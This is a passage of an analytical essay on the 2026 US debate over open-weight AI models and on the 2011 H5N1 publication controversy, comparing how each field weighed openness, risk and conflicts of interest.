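| Products built on models | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx | Lower costs and a choice of supplier |
| Investment | Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator | Cheaper inputs for the startups they own shares in |
| Non-profit work and lobbying | The Linux Foundation, Mozilla, American Innovators Network | Support for their missions, and in some cases for their corporate backers |
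| Minerals | Mariana Minerals | Perhaps cheaper software |

Nearly all of them would lose something if the government restricted open weights. Some had a particular interest in Chinese models. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026), Replit's president, Michele Catasta, said that Kimi K3 was "pretty exceptional" at design in early tests and that Chinese models put useful pressure on prices. DoorDash, which signed soon afterwards, has said it routes some internal tasks through Kimi.

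The list of signatories grew quickly. IT-Online printed 77 names within days, *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave a count of 235, and Microsoft reported more than 270 on 3 August. The growth is better evidence of momentum than of a strong argument, because a company takes little risk by becoming the two-hundredth to sign. Microsoft's August list has no university on it, though the letter presents universities as beneficiaries. It also omits the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes more of its work than almost any signatory. Perhaps nobody asked the institute, or it disagreed with some of the wording.

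### OpenAI's signature

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the signatories on the first day. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these were the leading sellers of closed models and would gain most from a crackdown on open models. Companies divided almost perfectly by business model that Friday, but Google and OpenAI both signed over the weekend.

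Google's signature is easy to explain, because it publishes the Gemma family of open models and rents out other developers' models through its cloud service. OpenAI's is harder to explain, because two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework. On 23 July Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing", but he did not oppose a ban outright.

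After OpenAI signed, the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models have a role. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its later report cited more than half a dozen current and former officials in government and industry.

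Even if the reports are right, OpenAI may not have contradicted the letter. The signatories oppose prohibiting open weights or restricting them prematurely, and a company could agree with that while asking the government to act against a few Chinese developers. The letter's wording was broad enough to attract more than 270 organisations, which also made a signature weaker evidence of what an organisation believes. OpenAI would probably have signed whether it believed in openness or only wanted to avoid being grouped with Anthropic as an opponent of it.

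Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position. That is true of the main division, but less so of Amazon and Google, which signed late to a letter that Anthropic refused to sign. Both are large investors in Anthropic, but they also rent out computing to people who run open models, so they had financial interests on both sides.

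### Anthropic's refusal

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He said the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition.

He disputed two of their claims about safety, arguing that open weights do not necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access does not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He also argued that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not help, because the people most likely to misuse the models are not legitimate American businesses.

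Amodei instead asked for stricter controls on selling chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He wanted the tests to determine whether open models are riskier, and so came closer to naming evidence that would change his mind than the signatories did in their letter. He did not say who would run the tests or what result would stop a release.

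Critics thought his motive was commercial. According to The Next Web, one wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese model developer 01.AI, was more interested in who had not signed than in who had. The Senate later proposed keeping 01.AI's models, among others, out of the Defense Department.

The critics are right that Anthropic would gain from much of what Amodei asked for. Fewer chips and less distillation would weaken the Chinese companies that undercut its prices. A mandatory test might also work as a partial ban on open weights, since a developer can add safeguards to a closed model that fails but cannot enforce them on published weights. But a company that wanted only protection from competitors could have sought a simpler policy, a ban on American firms using Chinese models. Amodei publicly rejected that ban,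 saying it would shield American companies without reducing his main concerns. His rejection is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives given the report that the company was privately lobbying for restrictions. Anthropic declined to comment on the Times's later report.

He also held this view before the dispute. He and Jack Clark both argued for caution over GPT-2 when they worked at OpenAI, so he is unlikely to have invented the argument in response to Kimi K3. Self-interest could still be a motive, because his employer was selling closed models, or about to, for most of that time.

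### US policy at the end of 2026

The administration backed away from bans after the industry protested. By early December 2026 it had not broadly restricted the commercial use of Chinese open models. Its policy by then had several parts, some of them only proposals:

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary federal review before release | Developers of the most capable closed models | In operation; reportedly leaves out open weights |
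| Public disclosure of Chinese models | American companies that use them | Under discussion in November |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers | Introduced in the House on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | The Defense Department | Proposed, not law by mid-October |
| Ban in federal systems and sensitive infrastructure | Agencies, contractors and operators | Recommended by two House committee chairmen in November |

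Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the administration would not publish its review framework, so outsiders know of the exemption for open weights only from leaks and press reports. The government has put more pressure on closed models than on open ones. It forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, and Brockman said OpenAI had to work "very closely with the government" before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

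The proposals in Congress concern where a model comes from, not how dangerous it is. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains that the Senate provision would also cover "derivative" models, such as those an American company had fine-tuned or distilled from a restricted Chinese model. A harmless document-sorting program built on Qwen could fall under the rule, while a dangerous American model would not.

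The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published their investigation on 20 November. They compared Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and good enough, and which Congress later spent billions of dollars removing. Their first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative. HuffPost's *Huang's Return To Nvidia Brings Open-Weight AI Debate To Forefront In Washington*, a reprinted Reuters report, says the chairmen want the government to give developers of American open models more computing power, for which Nvidia would sell many of the chips.

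On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy had been "strong support" for open-weight models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, was still lobbying Congress to preserve that access.

These measures could harm researchers more than the official support for open weights suggests. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, told Axios in July that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Dunivin's count of Chinese models in research papers supports his claim. A researcher who objects to a ban on Qwen might still accept a risk-based limit, such as a ban on any model that failed a safety test.

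### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July, four days after the open-weights letter, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. According to Willison, the signatories included Amodei and Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who by then ran his own company.

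The signatories risked little by signing the letter, even though they earn their living by advancing the technology that they wanted the means to slow. They asked for tools, not an immediate slowdown, and an international agreement would bind their competitors as well. A laboratory already in the lead might even welcome a rule that stopped others from overtaking it. A junior employee signing against her managers' wishes would have been stronger evidence of sincerity, but with executives such as Amodei on the list, many signatories knew that their superiors approved.

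Someone could consistently support both *Pacing the Frontier* and the open-weights letter, wanting today's models to be free to download and the next generation to arrive more slowly. But the two aims conflict if developers publish the most advanced models, because an agreement among a few laboratories cannot control what people do with weights they have already downloaded.

The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. If the companies employed 20,000 people (an invented figure), the 1,324 signatories would be less than 7 per cent of them. The others might have disagreed, feared for their jobs, disliked one sentence, or never seen the letter. Company signatures are even weaker evidence of researchers' views, since an executive can sign for thousands of researchers without asking any of them. Google's presence on Microsoft's list does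 not show what DeepMind's scientists think, and Anthropic's absence does not mean that everyone there agrees with Amodei.

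## Virologists and the 2011 H5N1 papers

Virologists fought over a risk-based limit on publication seven years before GPT-2's staged release, and their research was far more dangerous than GPT-2. In 2011 two groups made versions of bird flu that spread through the air between mammals. A US advisory board urged them to publish without the details, the researchers objected, and the board changed its mind within four months. Few disputes over AI models are as well documented as this one, whose records include votes, the reasons on each side, and a written accusation of conflict of interest with a written reply.

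### What the two groups studied

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that mainly infects birds and rarely infects people. About 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it have died, though doctors may have missed milder cases. Most had caught it from birds. Health officials feared that the virus would evolve to pass easily from person to person, and virologists disagreed about whether it could.

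Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, studied the question in ferrets, which catch and spread flu in some of the ways people do. Each group produced a virus that passed between ferrets through the air. The World Health Organization (WHO) concluded that this took relatively few genetic changes and that those changes could happen in nature, but the experiments did not show how likely that was. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, paid for both studies.

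Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he called the experiment "really, really stupid" and one of its findings "very bad news". These phrases caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and America. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka had sent his to *Nature*.

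### The board's advice and its reversal

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a group of outside experts with no power to give orders, to review both papers. The board's official statements appear in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In December 2011 its members unanimously advised the authors to publish their conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let others repeat the work. Members and others involved called this a first, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*. In 2005 the same board had let two papers on the 1918 pandemic flu virus go ahead.

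Officials promised to find a way to give the missing details to people who needed them. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced that they would pause this kind of experiment for 60 days while scientists and governments discussed what to do. The pause lasted about a year.

Board members explained their advice in *Science* later that month. They judged the possible harm to be "of unusually high magnitude" and admitted that their recommendation had no precedent in the life sciences. They compared the moment to 1975, when, during a voluntary pause in genetic engineering, biologists met at Asilomar, California, to agree on safety rules.

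The WHO then gathered 22 people in Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and shortened papers under tight security and favoured full publication, once the authorities had reviewed safety and explained the work to the public. They rejected the shortened versions because nobody had a system for sending the details to the right laboratories around the world and keeping them secret, and because the methods were not new, so knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing.

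After the authors revised their papers, the board met again on 29 and 30 March. All its members now supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and they voted 12 to 6 in favour of communicating Fouchier's data and methods after some corrections (NSABB, *Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). Most members thought neither paper would help anyone do harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought Fouchier's viruses had both properties.

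Kawaoka believed the board had changed its mind because it better understood the public health implications, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. In April the NIH's director, Francis Collins, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, accepted the advice, The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers Says US Govt* reported. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

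### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. European Union rules require a licence to export goods and technical information with both civil and military uses. The rules list bird flu viruses of this type but exempt basic scientific research. The Dutch government decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal counted as an export, the first time a European government had made such a decision, according to *Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017). Officials saw the licence as the only legal tool they had, according to a presentation hosted by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office.

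At first Fouchier planned to publish without a licence. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* reported that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012.

The weak point in Fouchier's defence was that he described his research as fundamental to qualify for the exemption, but said elsewhere that it aimed to prevent bird flu or find vaccines. Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, told Arms Control Law that this was "not so coherent". Both descriptions could be true, since a basic experiment can have practical benefits. But Fouchier used each one where it helped him, as Salesforce's chief scientist later did with his arguments about language models.

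The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court, but the court upheld it in September 2013. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar H5N1 studies would need a licence too. In 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling. UNODA's presentation dates the decision to 22 June and Arms Control Law to 15 July. The appeal judges held that the lower court should not have heard the case, because Erasmus already had its licence. They did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government had been right to require a licence. The Dutch government told parliament that its export controls still applied.

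The reason the hospital lost also makes its lawsuit stronger evidence that it acted on principle. The paper had been in print for more than a year when the first court ruled, so winning could not have helped get it published. But a win could have helped the group's later papers, so self-interest remains possible.

Enemark proposes a licence to send the findings only to selected recipients, as a middle course between censorship and full publication. He concedes that this would probably do less for individual scientists' careers than a journal article. Offering virologists such a licence would have tested their motives, much as offering structured access to a model does, because a virologist who needed the credit from a journal article would have had a reason to refuse.

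### The virologists' case and the later record

Fouchier and Kawaoka argued mainly that the results would help officials prepare. The table lists their arguments and those from the WHO meeting, with the replies.

| Argument for full publication | Reply in 2012 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Countries could watch for the dangerous changes and stamp out an outbreak early | Natural viruses might evolve differently, and surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain | No published study appears to measure how health agencies used the papers |
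| The data might help to develop vaccines and judge existing ones | The board saw no data on this in March 2012, according to one member | Nobody appears to have measured this either |
| Other scientists must be able to repeat the work | Spreading the methods widely was not responsible in this case | Full publication made replication possible |
| Terrorists have easier weapons | A government or other organisation might also misuse the work | No attack using the papers is publicly known |
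| Nobody could share the details selectively | The government should build a system for doing so | Officials concluded in 2012 that they could not build one quickly, if at all |

As with GPT-2, the lack of visible misuse is almost no evidence that publication was safe. If publishing the papers had created a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year (an invented figure), the chance of fourteen years without one would still be almost 99 per cent.

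The benefits the virologists claimed should be easier to check, as benefits were after the LLaMA leak. Fouchier made the most concrete prediction. In *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, he says that countries that detected the changes in the field "should act very aggressively to stamp out the outbreaks". Health agencies could test this by listing the occasions on which the H5N1 papers changed a decision. Nobody seems to have done so in fourteen years, which suggests that neither side was very interested in finding out.

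H5N1 has since spread among cattle. *Pandemic risk stemming from the bovine H5N1 outbreak* argues that researchers need to study the viruses that could easily evolve from those in circulation, and says cautious regulation and public hostility to virology since COVID-19 have deterred them. Its case for new experiments would be stronger with an example of what earlier ones achieved.

The argument that selective sharing was unworkable is partly right. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, describe scientists who discovered a new strain of a lethal nerve toxin in 2012. They left its genetic sequence out of their paper but gave the sequence to colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. So scientists can share selectively when a few trusted laboratories need the information. But flu surveillance involves laboratories in many countries, including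 those where the virus samples came from, and leaving some of them out could have damaged cooperation on the next outbreak. The majority of the board gave weight to that danger in March.

Leaving out the details would also have done little to prevent accidents. *A Plea for Caution* argued that the worst outcome was an altered virus escaping from a laboratory, which becomes more likely as more laboratories work with it. Full publication might have encouraged more laboratories to start, but the main remedy was to restrict the experiments. US policy later moved toward such restrictions.

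### Osterholm's letter

Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper, sent the NIH a six-page letter about the March meeting, and *Science*'s news service published a leaked copy in April. He wrote that the officials who chose the agenda and speakers had "designed" the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred", though he did not suggest a sinister motive. He thought they cared more about getting the government out of a dilemma than about weighing risks and benefits. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarised the letter for CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's centre at the University of Minnesota publishes. CIDRAP News disclosed the connection in its reports.

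His most serious complaint was that the experts who told the board how hard the experiments would be to repeat had "a real conflict of interest", as MDedge's *Controversy Over H5N1 Flu Continues* reported. Their laboratories did the same type of work, he said, and the board's decision would affect them. He also complained that nobody working on the front line of bird flu control had spoken. Officials at international animal health bodies had told him that the data would change little without major new resources.

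Pandemic Information News' *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012) reproduces Osterholm's quotation from an unnamed flu virologist. The virologist, who made altered viruses in his own laboratory, thought some outspoken colleagues were understating how much full publication would add to the risk. He also saw real benefits in the research and did not say which policy was best. His statement went against his profession's apparent interest, so it is more informative than a virologist's call for publication. But Osterholm chose whom to quote, and because the virologist is anonymous, readers cannot check what he stood to lose.

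Amy Patterson, the NIH official to whom Osterholm had written, replied on 25 April. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her answers:

- The board's task was to assess the revised papers and new data, not to reconsider its earlier advice on the original ones.
- Osterholm had received the draft agenda on 21 March, and her staff could find no comments from him in their e-mail.
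- He had not suggested any other experts to the NIH. He wrote that he had personally tried to get them represented.
- An official of the US Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had spoken for surveillance and control.
- Osterholm had found the classified security briefing "useless", but many other members had told her that it was "thorough and helpful".
- The board's own members were experts, whom the government had chosen for their ability to give impartial advice.

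Patterson's reply about the agenda is strong if the e-mail record is complete, because a member who sees a slanted programme in advance would normally object to it. Her last point is weaker, because a board member can know a lot about biology without knowing how easily a particular flu experiment can be copied, which is why the board invited flu specialists.

At least twelve members who had wanted the details left out of Fouchier's paper in December voted to publish them in March. Either new information or a meeting stacked in favor of publishing both papers could explain this. But stacking does not easily explain why Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's paper. The minority pointed out that Kawaoka had used less virulent strains. So some of the reversal came from facts about the papers, although the agenda may still have influenced members who were undecided about Fouchier's.

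The NIH also had an interest in the outcome. It had paid for the experiments, ran the board and organised the meeting. A finding that the work was too dangerous to publish would have raised the question of why the NIH had funded it. Patterson could have been entirely honest and still have thought the same speakers sensible because of that interest.

Osterholm directed one of five NIH-funded flu research centres, so he was criticising the agency that funded his work, which makes it more likely that he was sincere. The letter also raised his profile as a critic, but he declined to discuss it with CIDRAP News, and MDedge relayed a report that he had not leaked it.

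### Separating expertise from interest

The board needed answers to several questions, and the virologists who did these experiments were the best witnesses on only one of them.

| Question | Who knows most | Their likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone repeat the experiment from the paper? | Flu virologists | They want to publish similar work |
| Would the details improve surveillance? | Veterinarians and health officials in affected countries | They may want money and access to data |
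| Would anyone try to misuse it? | Intelligence agencies | They may prefer secrecy |
| Do the benefits justify the risk? | Nobody in particular | Everyone shares the risk |

Osterholm's unnamed virologist shows that even the question about repeating the experiment did not require specialists in exactly this research. Virologists in neighbouring specialties understand the techniques and would lose less from a restriction, but they are not neutral either. They may compete with the affected group for grants, and so have little objection to a limit on its papers, or fear that the next limit will apply to them.

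The affected scientists could explain their work and answer questions, and people without a direct stake could vote. The board did roughly this, since Fouchier and Kawaoka had no vote. But if Osterholm's account is right, the evidence it heard came largely from people on one side. A board could correct this by inviting at least one specialist to argue against publication and by asking every witness to say in advance what result would prove them wrong.

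The Netherlands' 2007 biosecurity code did little to settle whether Fouchier's work was acceptable. Fouchier sat on the code's advisory board, and van der Bruggen says that Fouchier consulted the code and was convinced that his work complied. Van der Bruggen did not think this hypocritical, because the code was meant to make scientists think and did not specify which experiments were acceptable. The Royal Netherlands Academy later proposed a permanent commission to advise researchers. In October 2014 the government refused, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that the offices were not independent because both were part of the government.

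### US policy from 2012 to 2026

On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review, the US government published a policy requiring federal agencies to check the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens for possible misuse. The board welcomed the policy because it thought officials should identify such problems early, not when a manuscript was ready to print.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments, often called gain-of-function research, that might make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of such projects before funding. *What next for gain-of-function research in Europe?* (Fears and ter Meulen, 2015) reports that a working group of European science academies also examined the subject and stressed the need for safeguards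 and policies.

A broader 2024 US policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order requiring officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for ending federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

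*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments that seek or risk any of seven outcomes, if the results could seriously harm society. Two of the outcomes are making a biological agent spread more easily and changing which species it infects. The ferret experiments had both aims, so the US government, which paid for them, would probably not fund them now. Projects that only might lead to such outcomes need a recommendation from a new national review body. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

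Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the previous rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones start from the possible consequences of the research. The new rules can therefore also cover dangerous viruses that were not on the list, but scientists now have to predict what an experiment might do. According to van der Bruggen, Fouchier's group had been surprised by its own result.

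The policy addresses the kind of conflict Osterholm complained about. The government must name the members of the national body and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Research institutions must set up committees of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict "with research under their review". That would still allow a scientist to judge a colleague's project shortly before the colleague judges hers, and the institution that employs them both would have an interest in approval. A critic quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked "who chooses who sits at the table".

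The policy only suggests that journal editors consider stricter review of papers on potentially dangerous work. Agencies had until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance, and funding for the doubtful category of research remained suspended until then. It is too early to know how many projects the rules will stop.

### The comparison with machine learning

| | H5N1 research | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
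| Official reviewers | A national advisory board that had reviewed flu papers since 2005 | Conference ethics reviewers, company staff and, since 2026, a voluntary federal review that reportedly leaves out open weights |
| Containment | High-security laboratories under official inspection | Test environments that companies build themselves, and nothing for a downloaded model |
| Funders' power | Public agencies pay for much of the work and can stop it | Companies pay for the largest models |
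| What publication gives away | A description of an experiment | With weights, a working system |
| Who can use it | Trained virologists with suitable laboratories | Anyone with a good laptop for small models, or money for rented computing for large ones |

The biosecurity board had no more formal power than a conference's ethics reviewers. Wasil and colleagues note that some scientists have said they would have published a paper even against the board's advice. But that advice carried the government's authority, and both journals waited for months. When a machine learning conference rejects a paper, the paper is usually already on arXiv.

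Funding gave the US government more reliable control, but not over everyone. According to Murdock and Koepsell (2014), in *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, Fouchier said that he "would not be silenced by the Americans anymore" and continued with European Union money. The 2026 policy acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would require new legislation. A funding ban would do even less in machine learning. It could prevent a university from training a dangerous model on a federal grant, but it would not stop Meta or Moonshot from training one.

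Virologists also stood to gain from publishing. Murdock and Koepsell point out that papers in prestigious journals bring visibility and better careers, and that Fouchier had industry ties, including patents. They argue that he did not bear the risk of speaking so openly, but they overlook the threat of prison, which he avoided by applying for the licence.

The research pause is harder to interpret. Flu researchers stopped part of their work for a year, which machine learning academics have never done for safety reasons. But the leading groups stopped together, so none fell far behind its rivals, and the pause may have helped prevent stricter rules. A machine learning researcher who held back a model in 2019 had no assurance that others would wait.

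Virologists and AI researchers both argued that defenders needed the details, that criminals had easier options and that experts could fill in whatever was missing. A shared belief in open science would explain the similarity, but so would shared incentives, since both fields reward publication. We can't tell from the arguments alone which motive mattered more.

### Where the parallel fails

The most important difference is that the virologists wanted to publish a paper about the altered viruses while keeping the viruses themselves in secure laboratories. The participants in the WHO meeting who favoured full publication also wanted the viruses to stay there, and called for an urgent review of the conditions for further work. The closest equivalent in machine learning is publishing a paper on how to train a model. Publishing the weights is more like sending samples of the virus to anyone who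 asks. A virologist could consistently defend publishing Fouchier's paper and oppose releasing a dangerous model's weights.

The difference is one of degree, because biologists can increasingly make organisms from written information. Enemark notes that a scientist may now obtain a virus with particular properties by learning a technique instead of receiving a sample. In 2002 American scientists reported making live polio virus from genetic material they had ordered over the internet. Using such a paper still takes training, equipment and materials, and a supplier can refuse an order for genetic material, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights needs only a computer that can run the model.

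The danger was also clearer in virology. H5N1 had already killed people, and flu pandemics had killed millions, whereas any harm from GPT-2 was hypothetical. Virologists accepted a pause in their experiments more readily than permanent omissions from their papers. Their reaction is some evidence that a field can resist secrecy even when the danger is grave and familiar.

The virologists could call the board wrong or timid, but they had little reason to dismiss its warning as marketing, because nobody had a product to protect by keeping the H5N1 details out of print. AI researchers have more reason for suspicion, because the company that judges the danger often also owns the product.

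Specialists without a direct stake ought to be easier to find in machine learning than in H5N1 research, because many more people understand the techniques. A meeting of 22 people in Geneva could represent most sides of the H5N1 question. Thousands of machine learning researchers could judge whether a model's weights would help a criminal, although many work for companies that sell models or rely on free ones.

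Virology and machine learning now overlap, and the 2026 policy treats them differently. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new forms of biological agents with software, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern. The restrictions apply once someone proposes to make the agent in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government would monitor such uses of AI without banning them. Under this policy, a virologist could not get federal money to repeat the ferret experiments, but a machine learning group could get it to train a model that designs viruses. The policy does not say whether the group may publish the model's weights.
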